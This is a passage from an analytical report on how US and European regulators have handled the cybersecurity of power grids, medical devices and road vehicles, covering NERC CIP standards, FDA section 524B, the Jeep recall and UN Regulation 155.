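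Utilities did not have to comply until about six years and three months after the Havex reports. According to NERC (2026), a drafting team was still asking the industry in May 2026 whether its latest supply-chain requirements were clear and practical enough to audit. In August President Trump, who can act on suppliers in a way that FERC cannot, declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment for the bulk power system. Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* notes that the order extends to software.

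### Intruders already inside

In December 2020, ten weeks after CIP-013 took effect, the public learned that attackers had broken into SolarWinds, whose software many organisations use to manage their networks. The attackers had inserted a backdoor into an update, which SolarWinds then signed as genuine and sent to its customers. A utility that checked the signature, as the new standard encouraged, would have found nothing wrong. NERC later reported that about a quarter of the utilities that share information with it had installed the affected software.

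The CIP standards relied heavily on a guarded boundary around each important network. They required little monitoring of traffic inside it, so an intruder who arrived in a trusted update had a good chance of moving around unnoticed. FERC had seen this gap before SolarWinds, and in June 2020 it asked publicly whether the standards adequately covered the detection of unusual activity. According to Miller's *FERC Quietly Closes The Books on RM20-12-000*, many respondents, including NERC and the utilities' trade association, said that existing standards and those under development were enough, or soon would be.

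FERC became stricter after the SolarWinds attack. In January 2023 it issued Order 887, which directed NERC to require monitoring inside the networks of high-impact systems and of medium-impact systems with outside connections. NERC filed the resulting standard, CIP-015, in June 2024, and FERC approved it in June 2025. The standard requires utilities to collect data on their internal network traffic, identify what is normal, and investigate deviations.

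No one has to comply with the standard yet. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* gives the deadlines as October 2028 for control centres and October 2030 for medium-impact sites outside them. A second version, which FERC approved in August 2026, adds systems that control electronic and physical access. Its last deadline is October 2031, almost eleven years after SolarWinds. Arguably the count should start earlier, because the attackers who cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 had already spent months inside the utilities' networks.

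### Where the time goes

Critics of NERC usually blame delays like these on the industry's role in drafting standards. The table breaks down the time, in months, for Version 5 and the two later standards.

| Stage | Version 5 | Suppliers (CIP-013) | Intruders inside (CIP-015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports of the attack to FERC's order | Not comparable | 25 | 25 |
| FERC's order to NERC's filing | 60 | 14 | 17 |
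| NERC's filing to FERC's approval | 10 | 13 | 12 |
| FERC's approval to first compliance date | 31 | 23 | 39 |
| FERC's order to first compliance date | 101 | 50 | 68 |

Drafting was clearly the main problem with Version 5. For the two later standards, drafting took only about a quarter of the time between order and compliance, and FERC had already used 25 months before it ordered anything. After the order, the longest stage for both standards was the time utilities had to prepare. The industry may still be partly responsible for that delay, because NERC's drafting teams also write the implementation plans that set the compliance dates. Ampyx Cyber points out that FERC could have approved the second version of CIP-015 as late as mid-2028 without changing any deadlines.

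Other evidence supports the critics more directly. A drafting project that began in 2016 produced revisions to the rules on virtualisation, the common practice of running several virtual computers on one machine. The *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), from the regional body ReliabilityFirst, lists July 2028 as the compliance date for those revisions.

Yet NERC can move quickly when FERC insists. Patel (2026), in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center and Other Computational Loads*, reported in July that FERC had told NERC to write rules for large data centres, whose sudden changes in demand can disturb the grid. By mid-October, according to Patel's *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (2026), the industry had approved them. NERC had already been studying the problem since 2024, but three months from order to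 final ballot is far quicker than its work on suppliers or internal monitoring. In 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write CIP-014, a standard on physical attacks, and NERC filed it on time. NERC also scheduled a vote for October 2026 on a revised procedure for writing standards.

The complaint that industry drafts minimal rules is harder to test. Utilities voting on their own duties have a reason to keep them light, and the first version of CIP-002 is good evidence that they did. The argument for industry drafting is that operators know what their equipment can tolerate. Michael McCaul, the senior Republican at the 2007 hearing, observed that ordinary security measures are harder to apply to control systems because these must run continuously. An outsider might reasonably order utilities to install every software fix immediately, but an operator would know which fixes require shutting down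 a generator. Miller and Shockley recall that the general security frameworks available in the early 2000s were written for office computers, and Miller doubts that utilities would have accepted anything they had not designed themselves.

Both men are nevertheless disappointed with the result. Shockley says that most violations are administrative and low-risk, that more than half of NERC's standards are under revision at any time, and that NERC has never produced good measures of whether the CIP programme works. Miller thinks the programme was useful at first but may now be failing because of too much paperwork.

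### Penalties

The law originally allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, a limit that has since risen with inflation. NERC was publishing penalties under the CIP standards by 2011, usually without naming the company.

The largest penalty on the public record is $10 million, which NERC announced in January 2019 for 127 violations by one group of companies. NERC classed 13 of the violations as serious risks, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal. It did not name the group, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy. A year earlier, a utility later named as Pacific Gas and Electric had agreed to pay $2.7 million after a contractor left records about more than 30,000 pieces of its equipment open to the internet for 70 days.

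Larger fines may exist that the public cannot see, because FERC and NERC staff decided in September 2020 to keep CIP penalty filings confidential. The details could help an attacker choose a target. CIP-013 took effect about a week later, so outsiders cannot tell when regulators first enforced it. The decision protects utilities that have not finished their repairs, but it removes much of the public evidence about whether the standards are working.

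### Cloud computing

In late 2026 there was still no approved standard for running the grid's important control systems on cloud services, where a utility rents computing from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. The existing standards do not forbid it, but they are written for devices, and auditors expect evidence for each one, such as when it last received a software fix. A cloud provider cannot supply that evidence because its services move constantly between machines in several data centres. Utilities have been able to store sensitive information about their systems in the cloud since January 2024, because NERC rewrote the requirements for that information to focus on who can read it, regardless of which machine holds it.

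ISO New England, which runs the grid in six states, and EDF Renewables, a power company, asked for broader changes in July 2023, according to NERC's *Cyber Security* (2024). Folkerth (2026) reports in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update* that the drafting team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to fit the cloud into the existing standards and gave up because too much would have to change. It then proposed a parallel set, the 100-series, which states objectives and lets each utility write a security plan for meeting them. A utility would have to use the new set for any system with a cloud component and could choose it for the rest. About 85 companies commented on the idea, mostly favourably. The ten team members Folkerth lists came from utilities, grid operators and a regional body, with none from a cloud provider.

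The team had aimed to finish a draft for a first vote in September 2026. In August, HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) reported that an informal comment period was still open on only four of the proposed standards, with a vote expected later in the year. On November 25, Faulhefer's *BCSI in the Cloud* (2026) still described the series as proposed. The Department of Energy published 244 pages of advice on cloud security on December 1, but the advice is voluntary and does not answer the compliance questions, as Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) explains.

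In *What I am proposing for cloud “regulation”* (2025), the consultant Tom Alrich thinks that the team has taken on an impossible task. He estimates that NERC would need two or three decades to write requirements for the 17 cloud-specific risks that he and the team have identified, while new ones keep appearing. He is probably too pessimistic, since a single objective can cover several risks. He also doubts that auditors can enforce objectives. For example, utilities must already "deploy method(s) to deter, detect, or prevent malicious code". A company that only installs software updates as they come out can argue that it complies, even though it has no protection against anything newer than the last update.

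Alrich's more pressing point concerns CIP-015. Many services that monitor internal networks run in the cloud, and auditors are likely to treat them as security systems that must meet the device-based requirements. Unless NERC changes those requirements before October 2028, utilities may be unable to use many of the products designed to detect the kind of intruder that SolarWinds let in. He believes seven small amendments would solve this in time, and he wants the team to make them first.

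## Medical devices in the United States

Congress did not pass a law on the computer security of medical devices until December 29, 2022, about 14 years after researchers first publicly attacked one in a laboratory. In the meantime the FDA relied mainly on guidance, which manufacturers could legally ignore. They mostly followed it because they could not sell a new device until an FDA reviewer was satisfied.

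### Attacks on a defibrillator and an insulin pump

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and gives it an electric shock if the rhythm becomes abnormal. Doctors adjust it by radio, using a special computer and a wand held within inches of the implant. In 2008 academic researchers showed that they could use this equipment to send a defibrillator an unauthorised command, according to *Medical Devices* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2010 another academic team stopped an insulin pump from working properly. In 2011 two security experts separately changed the amount of insulin that a pump delivered. One of the demonstrations worked from 100 feet away and another from about 300 feet. All the demonstrations took place in controlled settings, without patients.

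The attacks were possible largely because the devices had little or no way to tell an authorised user's signal from anyone else's. Three members of Congress requested the GAO report after seeing what the researchers could do, according to a congressional staff backgrounder, *Medical Devices* (2012).

GAO examined the FDA's 2001 review of the defibrillator and its 2006 review of the insulin pump. Reviewers had considered accidents, such as radio interference and faulty software, but not deliberate attacks, which officials said they had not thought realistic at the time. The officials compared the devices to a scalpel, which the FDA reviews for its risks in surgery even though a criminal could use it as a weapon. The comparison is weak because a manufacturer can design a pump to block unauthorized commands but has no similar way to prevent someone from using a scalpel as a weapon. GAO also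 examined the FDA's 2012 review of a different defibrillator, four years after the first demonstration, and found that the agency had still not considered deliberate attacks.

The security measures carried medical risks. Experts told GAO that encryption could drain an implant's battery faster, and replacing the battery means surgery. Strict access controls might lock out an emergency doctor who needs to adjust a stranger's pacemaker. Two security researchers replied that newer encryption needed much less power, and other experts thought manufacturers were avoiding it partly because of the cost. GAO recommended that the FDA write a plan for information security, and the FDA's parent department agreed.

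### How voluntary guidance became hard to refuse

The FDA published draft guidance in June 2013 and the final version, FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2014), on October 2, 2014. It asked a company applying to sell a device to send in:

- an analysis of the hazards from both deliberate and accidental security failures;
- a table matching each risk to the protection against it;
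- a plan for supplying software updates;
- an explanation of how the company keeps its software free from tampering until it ships;
- instructions telling users what security the device needs around it.

In the Federal Register, the FDA (2014) stated that the guidance did not "operate to bind FDA or the public". At a webinar that month, whose transcript the FDA (2014) published, one participant asked what the agency would do if a company had not really followed the guidance. Abiy Desta of the FDA answered that it was only a recommendation, and that reviewers might discuss the risks with the company. Another participant, whose company had never supplied the recommended information, asked whether it would have to do so the next time it changed a device, even if the change had nothing to do with security. Desta said yes, and that the cybersecurity section of the risk analysis "would have to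 be complete".

The pressure to follow the FDA's voluntary security guidance came from the agency's review of new devices. Most new devices that need review go through 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest need premarket approval, which requires much more evidence. In either procedure, a reviewer who finds the security section inadequate can ask for more, and the company loses sales while it prepares a reply. The company could argue that the guidance is voluntary, but it would still have to convince the reviewer that the device was safe, so arguing would probably take longer than answering the question.

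The HHS inspector general's 2018 report, *FDA Should Further Integrate Its Review of Cybersecurity*, found that FDA reviewers used the 2014 guidance as general principles and often asked manufacturers for more information. If reviewers learned of a threat to one company's cardiac device, they looked for the same threat in similar devices from other companies. The FDA almost always ended up clearing the security side of an application because manufacturers supplied what it wanted.

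This is good evidence that companies answered the questions, but weaker evidence that their answers made devices safe. The investigators examined 22 applications, all for devices that the FDA had cleared or approved in 2016, so the sample could not include companies that gave up. The checklist that FDA staff used for rejecting incomplete applications left out cybersecurity. The inspector general recommended adding it, the FDA agreed, and in February 2020 the inspector general closed the recommendation as implemented.

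The FDA had the most leverage over a company while its application was pending, and much less once the device was on sale. In 2018, according to MedTech Dive, the agency called for new powers to require companies to design devices that could receive security updates and to have procedures for quickly disclosing weaknesses in products already on the market.

### Symbiq and the pacemaker recall

Hospira's Symbiq pump delivered fluids and drugs to hospital patients. On July 31, 2015, the FDA told hospitals that an attacker could reach the pump through their networks and change the dose (American Hospital Association, 2015). Hospira and an independent researcher had confirmed the weakness. The FDA "strongly" encouraged hospitals to switch to other pumps. The law firm Snell & Wilmer called this step unprecedented in *FDA Issues Unprecedented Alert Over Medical Device Cyber Security Risk*.

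SecurityWeek reported that Hospira had retired Symbiq on May 31 and expected it to be off the market by the end of the year. The FDA could therefore tell hospitals to stop using the pump without taking away a product that Hospira still wanted to sell. It could not tell them to stop using pacemakers in the same way, because surgeons have to remove those from patients.

In December 2016 the FDA issued guidance on devices already in use. The agency asked companies to keep looking for security weaknesses after a device went on sale, to work with outsiders who found them, and to distinguish routine problems from those that created an uncontrolled risk to patients. According to Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA medical device cybersecurity timeline*, this guidance is still current.

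By then a dispute over heart implants was four months old. In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, published a report on supposed security flaws in devices made by St. Jude Medical. The company contested the report and sued for defamation, according to The Washington Times (2017). At least some of the flaws were real, though Muddy Waters had an obvious financial interest in alarming people. In January 2017 the FDA issued an alert about St. Jude's implants and the transmitter that patients keep at home, and Abbott, which had just bought the company, released a first software fix. Regulators later criticised Abbott in a letter for not thoroughly investigating and addressing the risks, according to Fischer (2017).

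On August 29, 2017, the FDA announced a second fix, for the pacemakers themselves. ICS-CERT's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the government's emergency team for control systems, describes the flaws. A skilled attacker close to the patient could get around the pacemaker's identity check and send it commands, or run down the battery by repeatedly waking its radio. Two of the models also transmitted patient information without encryption.

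About 465,000 patients in the United States had one of these pacemakers, according to the American Hospital Association (2017). Morris (2017), in *465,000 Pacemakers Recalled on Hacking Fears*, described the action as a voluntary recall, but patients could keep their pacemakers and have the new software installed in about three minutes during a visit to their doctor. Both the FDA and Abbott advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution.

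The FDA left the decision about the update to patients and their doctors, because new software can go wrong. Abbott's list of possible failures ranged from lost settings to a pacemaker that stopped working completely. Its medical advisers suggested that patients who depended on their pacemaker for every heartbeat consider having the update where temporary pacing equipment was available. If, hypothetically, one update in 5,000 caused a malfunction, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would cause 93 malfunctions. There had been no known attacks, and nobody knew how many the update would prevent. The FDA's approach was reasonable, but it meant that some pacemakers would keep the flaws.

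### No documented injuries

Before December 2022, apparently no one had documented a case of a deliberate attack on a medical device injuring a patient in the United States. GAO found none in 2012. The FDA lists 18 security alerts, 17 from before the statute, and says it knows of no injury, death or deliberate targeting of a device in clinical use in any of those cases.

However, the FDA would have had trouble finding such a case. Its database of injuries and malfunctions depends on hospitals and manufacturers recognising what happened, and GAO warned that people filing reports might not see the relevance of information security. A pump that delivers too much insulin after an attack may simply look broken. Manufacturers must also tell the FDA each year about defects in their devices that are reported in scientific literature, but the annual reports that GAO examined for the defibrillator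 and the insulin pump did not mention the researchers' attacks.

Malicious software not aimed at a particular patient had also reached real equipment. FDA's *Select Updates for the Premarket Cybersecurity Guidance* (2024) cites a May 2017 press report that the WannaCry ransomware had infected medical devices. In its 2025 guidance, the FDA wrote that cyber incidents had disabled devices and hospital networks and disrupted care. Such disruption can harm patients even if their records don't mention a cyber incident.

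Nuclear regulators acted after September 11, and Congress made grid standards mandatory after a blackout. Congress took a long time to pass a security law for medical devices, but it did so without waiting for a disaster, in response to demonstrations, warnings and the FDA's request for more power. A bill on the subject, U.S. Congress' *H. R. 7084* (2022), reached the House in March 2022, and that December Congress included device security as section 3305 of a large spending act.

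### What section 524B requires

The spending act added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, applies to any "cyber device", meaning a medical device that contains software the manufacturer has installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to attack.

The FDA reads "can connect" broadly. *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance for medical devices, again* (2025), published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the FDA includes devices that could connect by accident, and that Bluetooth or a USB port is enough. If a company fits a USB port to a blood analyser so that technicians can service it, the FDA would treat the analyser as able to connect to the internet, even if the company never meant it to go online. A mechanical pump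 with no software would fall outside the law.

A company that applies to sell a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with weaknesses after the device goes on sale, including those that outsiders report. It must also have procedures that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. It must supply software fixes for known, unacceptable weaknesses on a regular schedule, and for critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. It must also provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including those the company bought or took from open-source projects. When somebody finds a flaw in a widely used component, the list makes it much easier to identify the affected devices.

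Most of this was familiar. Jessica Wilkerson, an FDA adviser on cyber policy, said the FDA had already included these things in its guidance and general approach (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA premarket cybersecurity guidance clarifies SBOM requirements*). The statute mainly changed what the FDA could do about a company that disagreed. *From Vulnerability to Violation*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the FDA can now refuse to authorise a device because of its security alone. Failing to maintain the required security procedures is also now an offence under the act, which gives the agency some of the power it had lacked over devices already on sale.

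The law took effect on March 29, 2023, 90 days after it passed. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023) said that until October 1 the agency would generally help companies complete their applications instead of turning them away for missing security information. From that date it could refuse to accept an incomplete application. The agency issued this policy without inviting comments first because 90 days did not leave enough time. Since October 2023 companies have also had to file nearly all 510(k) applications on an electronic form, and the FDA puts an application on hold if the cybersecurity section is incomplete, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

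| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator demonstration | 2008 | |
| First guidance on security in applications | October 2014 | About 6 years |
| Statute passed | December 2022 | 8 years 3 months |
| Statute in force for new applications | March 2023 | 3 months |
| FDA may refuse incomplete applications | October 2023 | 6 months |

Nuclear plants had more than eight years to comply with their rule, while device manufacturers had three months, followed by six months of leniency. Manufacturers could meet this schedule partly because reviewers had been asking them similar questions since 2014. The law was also easier to meet because it applied only to new applications, so nobody had to alter equipment that hospitals and patients were already using.

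### Rewriting the guidance

The statute contains little detail on how to make a device secure, so manufacturers still depend on FDA guidance. The FDA began trying to replace its nine-page 2014 guidance in October 2018. In the first draft, it asked for a list of hardware components as well as software, which companies said was too burdensome. It dropped the hardware from the second draft, in April 2022, and published the 57-page final version on September 27, 2023. Replacing this nonbinding document took almost five years, about twice as long as the NRC took to finalize its proposed computer security rule.

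| Final version | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | First guidance on security in applications |
| September 2023 | Much more detail on analysing threats, listing software and managing risk |
| June 2025 | New section explaining how to comply with section 524B |
| February 2026 | References updated to match new rules on manufacturing quality |

In the 2025 version, the FDA also asked companies to consider attacks on many devices at once. Its example was a ward where all the bedside monitors restart together and there are too few nurses to check every patient in person. The 2026 version, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), was a minor revision. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA had adopted an international standard, ISO 13485, as the basis of its manufacturing rules, so the guidance had to refer to the new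 clauses. The FDA has dealt with AI in devices separately, through drafts and review questions.

Section 524B also lets the FDA add requirements by regulation, which would make some of its guidance binding. It had not done so by mid-2026, according to Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device manufacturers. The FDA may see little need to, since it can revise guidance more easily and can now refuse an application that lacks reasonable assurance of security.

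### Enforcement and the False Claims Act

The FDA can enforce section 524B by keeping a device off the market. Outsiders see little of this because the agency does not normally disclose pending applications and companies have no reason to publicize a refusal. The FDA's own policy allowed it to enforce the law from October 2023, so it may have first done so then or later. If a critical letter counts as enforcement, the FDA began with Abbott in 2017, more than five years before the statute.

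The Justice Department has meanwhile turned to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that obtained it through false statements. A private person who knows of the deception can sue on the government's behalf, and a whistleblower did so against Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA. According to Morgan Lewis, the whistleblower alleged that Illumina had ignored security weaknesses in its products and so misrepresented them in grants and contracts with agencies such as the National Institutes of Health. Illumina settled with the department in 2025.

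The complaint and settlement relied on the FDA's older Quality System Regulation, which covers how companies design and make devices in general, and did not mention section 524B. The case suggests that prosecutors can use a general quality rule against poor security without waiting for a specific one. But Illumina settled, so no court ruled on that argument. The False Claims Act also applies only where federal money is involved. Morgan Lewis expects section 524B to make such cases easier. A company now has to make specific statements about security to the FDA, and a whistleblower can compare them with what the company did.

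### Devices that cannot be updated

Section 524B covers only new applications, and hospitals keep equipment for years, so many devices in use will be outside the new requirements for a long time. Under the statute, the FDA keeps its existing authority over the security of older devices, but that authority consists mostly of the tools the agency used for Symbiq and the pacemakers.

Those tools work best when the manufacturer can supply a fix. In June 2019 the FDA warned about certain Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps and recommended that patients replace them with better-protected models. In December 2021 Fresenius Kabi found that about 1,200 of its infusion pumps needed new hardware and recommended temporary protective measures until it could replace them. A patient can swap an external insulin pump fairly easily, and a hospital can replace a bedside pump if it has the money, but replacing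 an implant requires an operation that may well be more dangerous than the flaw.

Section 524B also applies to an older device if its manufacturer wants to make a change that needs FDA review. Morgan Lewis points out that a device with outdated hardware or software may be unable to meet the requirements, and that the 2025 guidance does not explain what its manufacturer should do. The manufacturer might have to redesign the device substantially, or it could abandon the change, which would leave patients without the planned improvement. Changes that only fix security problems are less of an issue, because the FDA has said since 2014 that it does not generally need to review them in advance.

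Morgan Lewis says the statute contains no exceptions for these devices, but it does allow the FDA to exempt whole types of device by publishing a list. The agency could therefore let manufacturers keep improving old products that cannot meet the new requirements. Hospitals would still have to protect the exempted devices, for example by keeping them off their main network.

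## Road vehicles and aircraft

FDA reviewers could make voluntary guidance hard to refuse because companies needed their approval before selling a device. Aircraft makers likewise need approval from aviation authorities, and carmakers in Europe need it from governments, but NHTSA does not approve cars before they are sold. American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the agency mostly acts once the vehicles are on the road. The United States has therefore dealt with insecure cars through recalls and advice, while Europe has made security a condition of sale.

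### Attacks on cars, 2010 to 2015

In May 2010 a team from the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, published *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*. They had plugged a laptop into the diagnostic socket that mechanics use and sent messages over the car's internal network. They could stop the engine and disable the brakes, because the car's computers generally acted on any correctly formatted message, whoever had sent it.

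In August 2011, researchers at the same universities showed that an attacker could break into a car without being inside it. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* described attacks through the car's Bluetooth and cellular connections, a doctored music CD, and the diagnostic equipment in garages. This answered an obvious objection to their earlier work, that someone already sitting in the car can do plenty of harm without a laptop. The researchers did not name the manufacturer, but Wired reported in 2015 that the car was a Chevrolet Impala and that General Motors had taken almost five years to protect its vehicles fully. NHTSA had the same recall powers in 2011 as in 2015, but no recall followed the 2011 paper.

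The hacking of a Jeep Cherokee changed this. Krisher (2015), in *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking*, reported that two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had taken control of the Jeep over the internet. They got in through the entertainment system and could change the car's speed and work its brakes, transmission and windscreen wipers.

Fiat Chrysler's American company later gave NHTSA its own account of the flaw (FCA US, 2015). A communications port in the radio had unintentionally been left open, and it accepted commands without checking who had sent them. The radio's firewall also let outside devices connect by default. The following order of events is based on the company's account, NHTSA's files and Krisher's report.

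| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Outside testers find the weakness for Fiat Chrysler |
| July 2014 | The first improved radios go into 2015 models |
| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek first tell the company about their research |
| July 14, 2015 | A company committee approves free software updates under an extended warranty |
| July 15 and 17, 2015 | The company briefs NHTSA by telephone |
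| July 20, 2015 | NHTSA receives the researchers' report |
| July 21, 2015 | Wired publishes an account of the attack |
| July 23, 2015 | The cellular carrier finishes closing the port nationwide, and the company decides on a recall |
| July 24, 2015 | NHTSA opens an investigation of the recall |

Miller and Valasek published their full technical paper in August, after the recall. When Fiat Chrysler briefed NHTSA, it had known about the weakness for 18 months and about the pair's work for nine months. During that time it had been improving the radios in new cars but had not offered a fix to people who already owned affected cars.

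On July 15, Fiat Chrysler told NHTSA that it planned to send a technical bulletin to dealers and letters to customers, rather than issue a recall. According to Krisher, the company offered updates to the owners of 471,000 vehicles shortly after the Wired article, and documents showed that safety regulators had urged the wider recall. The flaw had not changed between July 15 and July 23, but the public now knew about it and NHTSA had the researchers' evidence. Fiat Chrysler also had reason to cooperate because it was facing penalties for delaying other recalls. On July 26, it agreed to a settlement worth up to $105 million.

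The recall covered about 1.4 million vehicles. Closing the port on the cellular network removed the long-range danger at once, without any action by owners. Fixing the remaining weaknesses required new software. Owners could install it from a USB drive that the company mailed to them, or have a dealer do it. In early August the company found that certain Jeep Renegades had the same problem, and a second recall followed.

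### Treating a security flaw as a safety defect

American law requires a manufacturer to notify owners and provide a free repair if its vehicles have a defect that affects safety. The law defines "defect" broadly and does not limit it to parts that wear out or break. NHTSA could therefore apply the law to a software weakness without first writing a rule about software security.

The agency made this step explicit in a September 21 letter to the company, defining the alleged defect as "unauthorized third-party access to networked vehicle control systems resulting from software security vulnerabilities" (NHTSA, 2015). Under that definition, a car can be defective even when every part works as its designers intended, if a software vulnerability lets an intruder access its control systems.

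It was also unusual to act with so little evidence of harm. Defect investigators normally look for a pattern of complaints and crashes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), which opened the investigation, shows that the agency had counted no complaints, crashes, injuries or deaths, only one item under "other", the researchers' demonstration. Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no real attack on any of its vehicles, though some had been on the road with the flaw for up to three years.

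The investigation also let NHTSA ask about security well beyond the radio. In its letter, the agency requested the security standards Fiat Chrysler had used in designing the vehicles, the company's threat analyses, and the results of its penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. The agency also asked how the company would detect an attack and how its vehicles checked that new software came from an authorised source. Failing to answer could cost the company up to $7,000 a day, up to a total of $17.35 million. FDA reviewers were asking device manufacturers much the same questions at the time.

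NHTSA called the recall "an important precedent", and it is useful but limited. Fiat Chrysler described the recall as voluntary and said in its announcement that no defect had been found, so no court has ruled on NHTSA's reading of the law in this case. A manufacturer with more to lose could contest that reading. The approach also depends on somebody finding a flaw and telling the regulator. NHTSA can order a carmaker to repair an open port, but its recall power does not let it require every carmaker to look for open ports before selling a car.

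### Advice in the United States

Engineers had their own guidance before the government issued any. In January 2016 SAE International, a professional body that writes vehicle standards, published J3061, a guidebook on building security into vehicles. NHTSA published its first best practices that October, more than a year after the Jeep recall. For cars, enforcement therefore came before official guidance, the reverse of the usual order.

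NHTSA issued a draft revision in 2021 and in 2022 published the final version, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*, which remains non-binding. According to *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance* (Oberti, Abrate and colleagues, 2024), the agency drew on its own research, voluntary industry standards and public comments, and plans further updates.

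On the day the Wired article appeared, two senators introduced a bill to require security standards for cars, but Congress did not pass it. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a binding rule that bars certain connected-car technology with links to China or Russia. The rule restricts who may supply the technology but does not set a minimum level of security for the rest of the industry.

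NHTSA's advice puts less pressure on companies than the FDA's 2014 guidance did, because no official can delay the sale of a car. A carmaker that ignores the advice risks a recall, a lawsuit and bad publicity if someone later finds a flaw. Those risks may be enough to persuade a large company, but they are a weaker incentive for a company that thinks nobody will look for flaws.

### How UN Regulation 155 works

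The United States has not joined the agreement behind the UN vehicle regulations. A UN task force began work on cybersecurity in 2016 and held its 17th meeting in January 2020. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* lists 119 documents from 2020 alone. Governments, carmakers, parts suppliers, parts distributors and makers of repair equipment proposed changes. Under the final text, the regulation does not override other laws on replacement parts or on authorised access to a vehicle's data. This matters to independent garages because a manufacturer can shut them out in the name of security.

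The forum in Geneva adopted the regulation in June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021. In the European Union it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles of the main categories since July 2024. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, gives later EU dates for models built in small numbers, the last in July 2026.

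UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, sets out a procedure with two approvals, one for the company and one for the vehicle:

1. The manufacturer shows an approval authority that it has a cybersecurity management system, meaning the people and procedures it uses to find and deal with risks. The authority issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.
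2. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer identifies the critical parts and assesses the risks to them, including risks from suppliers and from systems outside the vehicle.
3. It protects the vehicle against those risks and tests whether the protections work.
4. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high.
5. If the manufacturer has left out a required threat, protected the vehicle inadequately or supplied too little information, the authority must refuse approval.
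6. After approval, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles for attacks and reports to the authority at least once a year.

The manufacturer must keep monitoring until no vehicle of that type is still in use. If it reports too little or does not respond properly to problems, the authority can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate, and the manufacturer may then lose its approvals for individual models as well.

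An annex contains about 30 numbered threats, with examples, and a list of protections. One example is an internet port needlessly left open, which was the flaw in the Jeep. Suppose a company wants to sell a delivery van whose cargo doors open through a phone app. The company must consider remote unlocking of the doors, which is another of the annex's examples, as well as attacks on the computers that relay the app's commands, theft of the secret keys that identify a genuine command, and employees who abuse their access. For each risk, it must apply the protections in the annex or, if those are irrelevant or insufficient, find something else that works.

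The regulation combines a management rule with a prescriptive list. The list gives authorities something definite to check, so a company cannot satisfy them with well-organised procedures that overlook a known attack. New attacks will not be on the list, but manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", a phrase that could cover text planted to mislead an AI system. The phrase is weak because the manufacturer makes the initial decision about what is relevant.

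The Vehicle Certification Agency describes its work as audit-based and says it interviews company staff as well as reading documents. This gives individual authorities a good deal of discretion. Since an approval from one country is valid in the others, a manufacturer might apply wherever the auditors are least demanding. To prevent this, the regulation requires each authority to share its methods with the others at least 14 days before it first uses them. The others can comment, and an international working group must settle disagreements about interpretation.

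### Models withdrawn from sale

The clearest effect so far is that manufacturers stopped selling some older cars in the European Union. Porsche withdrew the petrol Macan, one of its best-selling models, in 2024 because it did not meet the regulation. It also withdrew most versions of the 718 Boxster and Cayman. Volkswagen gave the rules as a reason for ending production of the Up, a city car, which would have needed a new electronic architecture that the company considered too expensive.

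These were old designs near the end of production, and their makers had other reasons to replace them. For types approved before July 2024, the regulation also allowed a manufacturer that could not have followed the new management system during development to show that it had adequately considered security in some other way. Porsche and Volkswagen evidently decided that the necessary changes would cost more than the remaining sales were worth.

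The withdrawals show that the regulation had force, since companies gave up revenue because of it. They also show the value of a deadline for models already in production, which the American law on medical devices lacks. Porsche could not sell the petrol Macan in the European Union after July 2024, but continued to sell it in the United States. The regulation did not require manufacturers to improve cars that customers already owned.

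There is little public evidence on whether European cars are now harder to attack. The regulation requires authorities to tell each other about refusals, but they exchange approval documents through a secure database, so outsiders cannot easily learn how often an authority demanded changes. Attack counts would not show whether security has improved either, because there were hardly any known malicious attacks on moving cars before the regulation. The best evidence would come from independent testers who tried the same attack methods on comparable models from before and after 2022.

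Oberti and colleagues point out that the regulation makes the vehicle manufacturer alone responsible, although much of a car's software comes from other companies. When somebody finds a flaw in a component, the supplier often does not know the design of the whole vehicle, and the manufacturer may not have the supplier's risk analysis, so neither can easily judge how serious the flaw is. Some suppliers want certificates for their own procedures, which would give them more independence and relieve the manufacturers of part of the work.

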